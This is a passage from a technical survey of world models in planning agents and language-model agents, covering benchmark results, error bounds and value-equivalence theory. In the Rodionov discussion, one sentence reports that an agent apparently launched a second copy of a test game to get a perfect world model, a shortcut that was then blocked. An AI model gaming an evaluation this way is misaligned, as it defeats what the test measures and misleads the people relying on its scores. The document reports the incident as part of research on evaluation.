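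Fine-tuning tests measure how readily a network applies what it has learned to a new task. A network could use an internal representation of the board to choose legal moves, yet learn the new task from another feature of the game that fits the examples. A poor score is therefore good evidence that the network will generalise badly from a few examples, but weak evidence that it doesn't represent the board. Grouping together boards with the same legal moves isn't conclusive evidence either, since the taxi network groups intersections in this way and still tells nearly all of them apart.

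Richens and colleagues argue more generally that experiments that alter activations are circular, because they presuppose a causal model. To predict what a change should do, researchers must already have an idea of what the activations represent and how that affects the output. For example, before Li and colleagues could count errors, they had to suppose that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

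The objection identifies a real limit, but calling the experiments circular is too strong, because the supposition could have turned out to be false. If it were false, changing a disc would not have produced the legal moves for the new board. Random changes to the Sokoban agent's plan mostly failed to redirect it, and the chosen changes would have failed too if the plan had played no part in its decisions. However, these experiments can't find a variable that nobody has thought of. Li and colleagues looked for whether each disc was black or white, and missed the simpler code, which records whether the disc belongs to the current player.

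Tests of outputs need a similar assumption. Vafa and colleagues had to know the streets of Manhattan before they could check the routes, and they acknowledge that their methods can only compare a network with a world model someone has specified. The extraction method of Richens and colleagues doesn't require a guess about what the activations represent, but it needs an agent known to be competent at the right goals, and none of the networks in these experiments has met that condition.

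## Experiments with agents that plan on a learned model

The networks in the last section had to develop a world model on their own, if they developed one at all. Many engineers instead build the model as a separate component and program the agent to use it. Experimenters can then change only the model to find out how accurate it has to be, but they can't use such agents to find out whether a world model is necessary.

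All agents that plan on a learned model work in a loop. The agent, or someone else, acts in the environment and records what happens. A network learns from these records to predict the results of actions. The agent uses the network to simulate several courses of action, then picks one and acts. The new experience can go back into training. Researchers call the simulation imagining, and each simulated sequence of steps a rollout. The main designs differ in what the model predicts and in whether the agent imagines while it acts or beforehand.

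### Planning a few steps, then planning again

Suppose a robot has a picture of its goal. An encoder turns the picture into a list of features, *z<sub>g</sub>*. The robot looks for the sequence of *H* actions whose predicted result is closest to those features:

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1}=\arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}}\left\|\hat z_{t+H}(a_{t:t+H-1})-z_g\right\|_1.$$

The agent searches by sampling many action sequences at random, keeping the best few, sampling new ones close to those, and repeating. It then carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. As Zhu notes, replanning helps because each new observation corrects for earlier prediction errors.

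*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that works this way. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model predicts the features of the next image instead of the image itself, so it can leave out details that don't matter. Researchers at Meta trained an encoder on ordinary video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. They tested the arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. It reached a target position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. For the moving task, people had to supply two pictures of intermediate stages.

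Predicting features also made planning faster. The arm took 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes when it used a video generator as its model, even though it considered a tenth as many candidates with the generator. With the video generator, the arm also never managed to move an object to a new place.

A successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and gave each model only a picture of the final goal. The table compares their success rates on a real arm with those of π<sub>0.5</sub>, a policy that learned from demonstrations and takes written instructions.

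| Agent | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is loose because the agents differed in their training and in the kind of instruction they received. But the pattern is what one would expect from planning. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in π<sub>0.5</sub>'s robot training data, which consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks. An agent that plans towards a picture doesn't need demonstrations with the right label, though it still fails at most of the longer tasks.

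Another 2026 system, Slot-JEPA, makes predictions about separate objects. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that the system succeeded in 86.1% of attempts with a simulated arm, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 a different predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so making predictions about separate objects probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

### Practising inside the model

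An agent can also train a policy in advance on simulated rollouts from the model, so it doesn't have to search when it acts. Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging controller learned this way, and work on the Dreamer agents developed the idea much further.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer 3, the first agent to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. It practised in its learned model but also played the game itself for up to 100 million steps. A robot can't practise so freely, because a half-trained policy may break something.

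*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent, Dreamer 4, that learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play instead of playing the game itself. It first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Next, it learned to imitate the players and to predict when they had completed a task. Finally, it improved its policy by trial and error inside the model. A separate network estimated the rewards that would come after each rollout ended, so the agent could account for later rewards without simulating them.

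In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An experienced person needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. A version of Google's Gemma 3 model trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. A policy that only imitated the players but used the world model's internal features also did better than Gemma, so practice inside the world model explains only part of the difference.

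Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside each of several models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the best earlier model tested. The earlier model tended to add large structures that the player had never built. Dreamer 4's model predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it sometimes wrongly changes objects in the player's inventory.

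The model also needed few examples of actions. When Hafner and colleagues included the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it reached at least 85% of its full accuracy on two measures of image quality. Zhu counts passive video models as world models because what they learn transfers, and this result supports that reason.

### Tree search without predicting observations

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent MuZero, whose model converts the current position into a hidden state. For each action the agent considers, the model calculates a new hidden state and uses it to predict the immediate reward, the total future reward (the value) and the action that a search would probably favour. Training compares these three predictions with recorded games over five steps. The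 model never predicts an observation, and its hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board.

MuZero uses this model to search a tree of possible futures. At each point *z* in the tree, it explores the action *a* with the highest score

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

*Q* is the average value the search has found for the action so far, *N* is the number of times it has tried the action, and π is the model's prediction of how likely a search is to choose it. The factor *c* changes very slowly. The search therefore starts with actions that look promising but also tries the others over time.

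MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program with a perfect simulator of the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. It also beat the best previous model-free agent on 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, it still matched AlphaZero when both searched for about a hundred times longer per move than MuZero had in training. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping after about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think errors in the model may be the reason.

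### The worst that a small error can do

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how much a wrong model can mislead an agent about the value of a policy. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away counts γ<sup>*t*</sup> as much as one now. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the model has the right rewards, and that its one-step predictions never get the probability of any event wrong by more than ε (the total-variation error). Then for every policy,

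$$\left|\hat V-V\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One wrong prediction shifts at most ε of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). Those states are one step away, so the error changes the estimated value by at most γε/(1 − γ). The same error can occur at every later step, and the discounted sum of these changes is at most γε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. So the lemma doesn't guarantee that a model that is never wrong by more than half a percentage point is any use for telling a good policy from a mediocre one.

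Results in practice are often better because most errors don't have lasting effects. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at each step until it breaks down, which happens with probability 0.005 per step, and its model omits breakdowns. The model gives the robot's policy a value of 100. The model's one-step error is the same whether or not breakdowns are permanent, but the policy's true value is 67 if they are permanent and 99.5 if the robot is working again after one step.

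An agent can also choose well when its value estimates are inaccurate. If its model overestimates every plan by the same amount, the best plan still gets the highest estimate. An agent that replans after every action needs its model to be accurate only for the next few steps.

### How errors build up

The lemma assumes that the error stays below ε in every state, including states that occur only in the model's rollouts. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the model learns from real observations, but after the first imagined step its input is its own prediction. If that prediction is slightly unrealistic, the next one may be worse.

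How fast the errors grow depends on the system. Suppose each step adds a 1-millimetre error to a model's prediction of where a robot's hand is. If the errors are in random directions along a line, they typically add up to about 10 millimetres after 100 steps. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 100 millimetres. If the system also magnifies existing errors by 5% per step, as can happen when an object topples, the total is about 2.6 metres.

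Zholus and colleagues found that training on longer rollouts helps. They trained their first models to predict only two steps from their own output. On a task in which the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance, larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. When the last phase of training used ten-step rollouts and some sharper images, prediction error fell and planning improved steadily with the amount of training. Both changes were made at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the longer rollouts.

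For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues instead add a little noise to the past frames that the model receives, so that it learns to cope with small flaws in its own output.

### How planners find a model's mistakes

Planning makes errors worse, because an agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted value tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates. Searching through more plans makes the overestimate larger. Suppose every plan is worth 5, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 plans will appear to be worth about 7.5, and the best-looking of 10,000 will appear to be worth almost 9.

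*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the models learned by MuZero agents trained on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted total reward almost perfectly over a few steps, but less well over longer rollouts. They were also less accurate for action sequences that the agent rarely chose, since it had little experience of them.

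He and colleagues then replaced π in the search with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the search could go anywhere. They also estimated the value at the end of each branch with random rollouts, to isolate the model's contribution. This search worked with a perfect model. With the learned model, it worked poorly on one task and failed completely on the other two. MuZero's predicted policy therefore both saves time and keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is accurate. These were small agents on three games, and MuZero's results in Go suggest that a model with enough training can support much deeper search.

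Researchers use three other remedies:

- **Short rollouts.** In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues started each rollout from a real recorded state and stopped after a few steps, before errors could build up. On a simulated four-legged robot, their agent did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free agent did after 3 million.
- **Ensembles.** In 2018, Kurtland Chua and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and averaged their predictions for each plan. A plan that exploits one network's mistake will usually score badly with the others. Their agent learned to make a simulated cheetah run with an eighth of the experience that the same kind of model-free agent needed.
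- **Penalties for uncertainty.** In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues subtracted an amount from each predicted reward that depended on how uncertain the model was. They wanted the cheetah to jump, but had recordings only of an agent learning to run. The agent with the penalty scored higher than a similar one without it.

Each remedy has a drawback. Short rollouts leave out distant results unless something else, such as a value estimate, accounts for them. Networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake, especially about something missing from their shared data. A large penalty keeps the agent close to what is already in its data, even if a better option lies elsewhere.

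Dreamer 4 learns its policy from recordings, half of which show players succeeding at a task. Hafner and colleagues don't train the model's predictions on that half, because the model would then learn to predict success too often.

### Why the best predictor may not be the best planner

Engineers usually train a model to minimise its average error on recorded data, but then use it to choose actions. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). One reason for it, according to *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), is that the average covers all the data, while the planner's success depends on the states it visits. Another, given in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026), is that training compares predictions with what happened, but a planner has to rank actions that nobody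 took.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated the effect in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions, such as a coloured light. Wang and colleagues started with a perfect model and added noise to either group. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The agent succeeded 97% of the time with the first, whose errors were all in the distractions, and 37% with the second, whose errors were mostly in the relevant numbers. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, while error in the relevant numbers had one of −0.84.

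The planner in this experiment was designed to ignore the six distractions, so errors in predicting them could not affect its choices. A real planner that compares whole images could be misled by a distraction such as a flickering light. Even so, the experiment shows that total error alone is not enough to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

In *VPFlow* (2026), training a model to predict its own next internal state, instead of values, cut its prediction error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but on one task the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to zero. The low error meant little because the model had learned to give every situation nearly the same internal code, which is the failure Zhu describes.

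Planning can fail for reasons other than errors in the model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines an agent that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and concludes that the model needed no improvement. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced a learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, and planning still failed when the target was further away than the five-step rollout could reach. Agents like these choose the rollout that ends closest to the goal, which can be the wrong choice. For example, a robot close to its target but on the wrong side of a wall may have to move away from the target to reach the door.

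*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests classifying a failure as a search error if a different planner would succeed with the same model, computing budget and measure of closeness to the goal, and as a model error otherwise. Under that definition, failures caused by a misleading measure of closeness are also model errors, so replacing the model with a real simulator is still a useful extra test.

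In RoboJEPA, by contrast, models with lower prediction error planned better, and Zholus and colleagues recommend prediction error as an easier substitute for tests on real robots. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result. The RoboJEPA models differed mainly in size and amount of training, and greater size and more training probably reduced errors of every kind together, whereas Wang and colleagues deliberately moved errors from one part of the state to another. Prediction error is therefore a reasonable guide for comparing larger and smaller versions of one design, but a poor one for comparing models trained to predict different things.

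### Models that are right only about value

If only some errors matter, a model could concentrate on avoiding those. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. For a policy π and a function *v* that assigns a value to each state, let

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\right],$$

where π chooses the action *a*. This is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, on average. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same answer for every combination of the two.

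Suppose a push leaves a door wide open with probability 0.3, ajar with probability 0.5 and shut with probability 0.2. If these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0 to a robot, a push is worth 5 on average. A model that predicts "wide open" and "shut" with probability 0.5 each also gives an average of 5. The model is badly wrong about the door, but this robot can use it to value a push as accurately as it could with the true probabilities.

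Grimm and colleagues proved that when a network is too small to represent the environment exactly, training it for accuracy can miss a value-equivalent model that the network could have represented. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the idea to long-run value and shows, under a mild assumption, that reducing MuZero's training error also brings its model closer to equivalence for the policy that collected the data. Experiments by He and colleagues show that training doesn't make the model fully equivalent, since MuZero's reward predictions became less accurate over longer rollouts even for that policy.

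The disadvantage appears when the goal changes. Suppose the robot now has to let out a cat, which can get through a door that is ajar. A push is actually worth 8, but the simplified model still gives 5. If calling the caretaker is worth 6, the robot will call the caretaker when pushing would be better. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in their grid. When they changed the task so that the coloured light showed which of two goals was safe, a previously harmless model became a bad one.

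Grimm and colleagues also worked out how quickly this freedom disappears as a model has to be right about more value functions. A transition function for 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent numbers. If the model has to be right about ten independent value functions, for policies that together use every action, at most 1,000 of those numbers remain free. With twenty value functions, none remain free, and the model must match the true transition function. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues, in which competence at enough goals determines an accurate model.

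### A model for any goal, or one that people can check

An engineer who wants one model for many goals therefore has to train it to predict the world, and this may help even with a single goal. Rewards are rare in a game like Minecraft, but every frame gives the agent something to predict. When *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* tested Dreamer 3 without some of its training signals, the agent depended mostly on learning to reconstruct what it saw, and less on predicting reward and value. Similarly, He and colleagues suspect that a model trained to predict only value generalises worse when data is scarce.

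People who want to check an agent's plans have a further reason to prefer a general model. They can't use MuZero's model to predict whether a plan would set off an alarm unless the alarm affected the reward in training. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying an AI's actions against a world model, which would need to cover such side effects even if they don't matter to the agent's goal.

A model that produces pictures is easier to inspect, but the pictures can also mislead. RoboJEPA plans with features, and Zholus and colleagues trained a separate network to turn those features into video. That network also generates three frames between each pair the model predicts. A person watching the video might see a gripper close smoothly around a cup when the model had predicted only that the cup would end up in the air.

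## World models in language-model agents at work

Engineers gave the planners in the last section a component built to be the world model. A language-model agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line) may have no such component, or several that overlap. Its predictions can come from the network's weights, from the reasoning it writes before it acts, or from something outside the network, such as a file of notes or a program that simulates the task.

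### One web task, three models

Suppose an agent has to change the delivery address on an order in an online shop. Clicking "Edit order" opens a form for the new address but also cancels the customer's discount code without notice. A link in the account settings lets the agent change the address without cancelling the discount.

The weights hold whatever the network learned from text about other shops. An engineer can query them by giving the network the current page and an action and asking for the next page. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) calls a network used in this way a language world model. It predicts the next observation from a description *d* of the environment, the history *h* and the action *a*:

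$$\hat o_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid d,h_t,a_t).$$

The network predicts an observation, not a state, and an observation may show only part of what changed. Deleting a file, for example, may produce no output. A network could therefore predict the shop's next page perfectly and still miss the lost discount. Correcting the weights (θ in the formula) takes further training.

Before clicking, the agent might also write, "Editing may reset the order, so I'll try the account settings first." Anyone can read that prediction, and the agent can correct it as soon as it sees the next page. But the text is lost when the task ends or when software shortens a long history to save space. The written reasoning also may not have determined the click.

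The agent could keep a world model outside the network, either as a note that editing an order cancels the discount or as a program whose `edit` function removes the discount code. It reads the note or runs the program to get a prediction, and corrects either by editing the file. It can also replay all its past actions through the program to find every wrong prediction.

If the agent gets both the address and the price right, any of these models might explain its success, or it might have memorised the steps from a help page. So a high success rate alone is weak evidence of a world model. A study also has to test whether the agent's predictions are accurate and whether they affect what it does.

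### Predicting the result before acting

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can use prediction when choosing an action. It can simulate several actions and pick the best, or it can check one action it has already proposed.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulating world model on household tasks in a text game, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions. A second copy of the model predicted the game's response to each action, and a third estimated the chance of success from the predicted result. The agent took the action with the highest estimate.

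| How the agent chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Took one sampled action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among the four | 56.9% |
| Replies predicted by an untrained copy | 61.7% |
| Replies predicted by a trained copy | 66.4% |
| True replies, with an updated list of possible actions | 70.4% |

The two rows with predicted replies differ only in which copy made the predictions, so the gain from 61.7% to 66.4% is evidence that better predictions led to better choices. The agent in the last row had the further advantage of seeing which actions would be possible after each step. Without that information, true replies gave 65.3%, about the same as the trained copy's predictions. The trained copy predicted 99.7% of replies exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when they revealed new objects. No model can work out what is in an unopened cupboard, though experience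 of other houses helps it guess.

The researchers then used these comparisons to train the agent's policy. Acting alone, the policy improved from 57.1% to 65.3%, while training on majority votes made no difference. The new policy no longer uses a separate world model, and its success doesn't show whether it predicts anything.

Other systems apply the same idea to computer screens. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of Microsoft Office. The model describes in words what an action will change, then draws the next screen. An agent whose weights stay fixed compares the predicted results of possible actions before it clicks. The researchers report better decisions across a range of Office tasks. *R-WoM* (2025) predicts several steps ahead and uses retrieved tutorials to keep the predictions realistic.

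It is harder to show that an agent uses the predictions it makes in its own reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict an environment's responses raised its accuracy on command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, which was to fix a mail server, the trained agent correctly predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking the routing rules, so it changed the list of recipients. Before the training, the agent had the order backwards and ran out of time.

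The paper calls this direct evidence that better prediction caused the better performance. That claim is too strong, because the same training could have improved both. A more convincing test would be to change the prediction in the agent's written reasoning and check whether the agent's next action also changes.

### When a simulator doesn't help

Chu and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 400 works, report some much larger gains. SWE-World replaces real code execution with a learned simulator, and it raised a coding model's score on a benchmark of software problems from 6.2% to 52.0%. Because the simulator replaces the whole environment, this result doesn't show how much an agent gains by simulating an action before taking it. In another project, a language model turned a game's rules and records of play into a program, and a search algorithm used that program to plan. This system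 matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine of ten games. Its predictions do guide its moves, but it adds a search algorithm as well as a world model, so the comparison doesn't show how much the world model contributed.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an optional simulator for four kinds of task, including Sokoban and robot manipulation. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. With access to it, six models did worse on average, one did the same, and two improved by one or two percentage points. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in nearly all of them, yet Maverick's success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required every model to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

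Many agents kept replanning without making progress, or simulated only the action they already favoured. The rules of the test may also explain part of the loss, because in the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulation uses one of a limited number of steps and leaves fewer for real moves. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, the study shows that access to accurate predictions isn't enough. The household agent benefited from less accurate predictions because a fixed procedure compared all its options and chose for it.

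Khetarpal and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about partial models, tried limiting what the agent simulates. A simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and a search limited to four simulations looked for a good plan. In one version the search could try any action, while in the other it considered only actions that the language model had first listed as possible in the current state, such as moving a block with nothing on top of it.

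With three blocks, the unrestricted search never found a rewarding state, and the robot never finished within its ten-step limit. The restricted search found one after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With a perfect list of possible actions, the robot needed two steps. With five blocks, the restricted search earned about twice as much reward as the unrestricted search (1.56 against 0.79). With seven, it earned 0.21 against −0.84, though its results varied widely over only four runs.

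The same language model made the predictions in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that it predicts relevant actions more accurately. The search may have improved just because it had fewer useless branches to explore. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem about recovering a partial model from a competent agent's choices, because the researchers supplied the model and the search.

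### Rules written as code

Agents can also build a world model from scratch while they work. *One Life to Learn* (2025) has a language model write small rules in code, each with a condition and an effect, to explain what it has seen in a partly random world. In *Memento 3* (2026), an agent keeps a rulebook in ordinary language, turns it into a program and revises both without changing the network's weights.

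In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a program helps. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of coloured-grid games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover what its actions do and how to win. Schema is software that lets a language model write the rules as a program, replay the whole history to find wrong predictions, and search for a plan inside the program. The model then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first result the program did not predict.

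Scores depend on finishing levels in few actions, and 100 is the baseline set by first-time human players. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 on the 25 public games with its usual coding tools and 99.2 with Schema. To see which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues ran a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest games. It scored 72.9 with all the parts, 58.8 when it wrote its rules in prose, 62.3 without the replay check, 59.2 without the search, and 52.4 when it didn't stop at the first surprise.

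Some individual games show the difference between having accurate predictions and using them well. In one level, an agent without the search tool had a program that reproduced all 252 recorded transitions, but the agent worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. In another, an agent without the automatic stop assumed that refuelling stations were reusable, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

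In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) found a much smaller benefit from code on the same games. With GPT-5.5, agents that had to keep only a written description scored 58.9 at one level of reasoning effort and 72.5 at a higher one, while agents that also had to maintain a program scored 51.2 and 69.7. Agents that also had to simplify their program and check it against the record came first in every comparison, sometimes narrowly. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only a written description finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent that also had to simplify and check a program scored slightly higher, 98.8 against 96.0, but used more than three times as many computing resources by Rodionov's measure.

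These results are compatible with Schema's. Rodionov's text-only agents could still write and run temporary programs, and may have done so whenever a program was useful. A strong language model also seems to need less help from a permanent program, at least in games of this size. When a text-only agent succeeds, its notes may be incomplete, and nobody can tell from its score how much of its world model is in its weights or its reasoning.

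It might also have remembered the games, which became public in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked web searches, but a model could still recognise a game from its pictures. In an earlier experiment, an agent had apparently started a second copy of the game, which would have given it a perfect world model that it hadn't had to learn, so Rodionov blocked that too.

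Memorisation is a weaker explanation for differences between versions of one agent, since they all had the same weights. The agent that treated the refuelling stations as reusable evidently hadn't memorised the rules of that game. But only new or secret games can show how well these agents would do in a world they have never encountered.

Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra with Schema for 36 hours in MazeBench, a world of 256 rooms and 100 gems. The agent collected 33 gems, against a median of 29 for the top 50 human players, who had played for 37 hours on average. Early on, it learned that a player on ice slides until blocked. About 25,000 actions later, it used the same rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every step went as the program predicted. This is unusually good evidence of a world model, because the agent accurately predicted what would happen in a new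 place and relied on that prediction in its plan.

### Returning to an earlier state

If the agent in the online shop clicks "Edit order" and then presses the browser's back button, the old page may reappear without the discount. An agent that compares only the two pages will wrongly treat its mistake as undone.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether computer-use agents can return to an earlier state. They counted two states as the same if the same later actions have the same results in both, a definition taken from predictive state representations. They recorded successful runs on Linux and Windows tasks and kept only those that succeeded on every replay. They then took the computer to a point partway through a run, made a few wrong moves, and let the agent try to return to that point. After that, they replayed the rest of the original actions. The agent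 passed if the task still succeeded and the restored screen had matched the original.

Agents rarely went back without instructions to do so. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, recovered less than 1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also did poorly. When Bang and colleagues told the agents to return and showed them the target screen, recovery rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The agents therefore have some knowledge of how to reverse their actions but don't normally use it. None could recover reliably, though models stronger than those tested already existed at the time.

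Adding a recovery step had little effect on success at complete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, both within the variation between runs. After a failed recovery, agents sometimes acted on the state they expected instead of the actual one. In one case, an agent with a wrong model of its situation scrolled as if a font menu were still open, although a terminal window covered the screen.

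### Rules that tools never report

To discover the shop's discount rule, an agent must connect a higher price at the checkout with a click several pages earlier. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in World of Workflows, a simulated company database. In the paper's example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes its priority, but the tool reports only that the assignment worked. A later transfer that looks harmless then breaks company policy.

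Their system keeps a ledger with two parts, the current facts about the task and a list of hidden rules, which starts empty. After each practice run, a language model looks for changes that no tool reported, guesses which earlier action caused them, and tests the guess in a fresh copy of the database. In one case, the record suggested that the database raised the cost of any item that cost more than $10,000. This explanation fit the record but was wrong, and finding the mistake required an intervention. Trials with cheaper items showed that the database changes the recorded cost when someone creates an item.

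The finished ledgers contained 54 facts across four language models. The researchers compared them with the database's actual rules and found 49 fully correct, five correct but missing some conditions, and none false. So the agents had learned accurate predictions about hidden effects.

The system also used the hidden rules. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the full system completed 75% of the test tasks without breaking a policy. Removing only the hidden rules reduced this to 40%, so the model evidently couldn't supply them from memory. However, there were only 20 test tasks, so the difference is seven tasks. The test tasks were also new variants of the same ten types the system had practised on, and few real companies could give an agent a fresh copy of their database for every experiment.

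### Day-long tasks and the theorems

By late 2026, language-model agents can work on a single task for a day or more, as the MazeBench run shows. In the 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, competence at longer goals implies a more accurate world model. However, the theorem's assumptions exclude a live website, which changes without notice, has a database the agent can't see, and may not allow an order to be undone. The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents working on such websites have very accurate world models.

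A long task also does not necessarily have high goal depth. In the theorem's bets, the agent commits before a long series of events and cannot correct its choice. An agent that writes software can run its tests after every change. Suppose it predicts the result of each step correctly 90% of the time. A 50-step plan fixed in advance would then work about 0.5% of the time. If the agent can check each step and retry without harm, it will finish all 50 steps in about 56 attempts on average. Long tasks of this kind support Brooks's view that the world can serve as its own model. Completing a long task is stronger evidence of prediction when mistakes are harmful or the agent cannot see them, as with the cancelled discount.

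The theorems about memory by Nayebi and by Yamin and colleagues fit this kind of work better, because they allow for things the agent can't see. Suppose the shop's checkout page looks the same whether or not the discount has gone. An agent that reliably re-enters the code only when necessary must have kept some record of whether it clicked "Edit order". For a language-model agent, that record can be the text of everything it has done. The requirement is easy to meet while the whole history fits in the network's input, and meeting it doesn't imply that the agent has worked out a belief state. It is harder to meet when the history has to be shortened, because something must then determine what to keep. In the MazeBench run, software had shortened the history at least 20 times before the agent reached the second ice maze, but the rule about sliding was still in the program.
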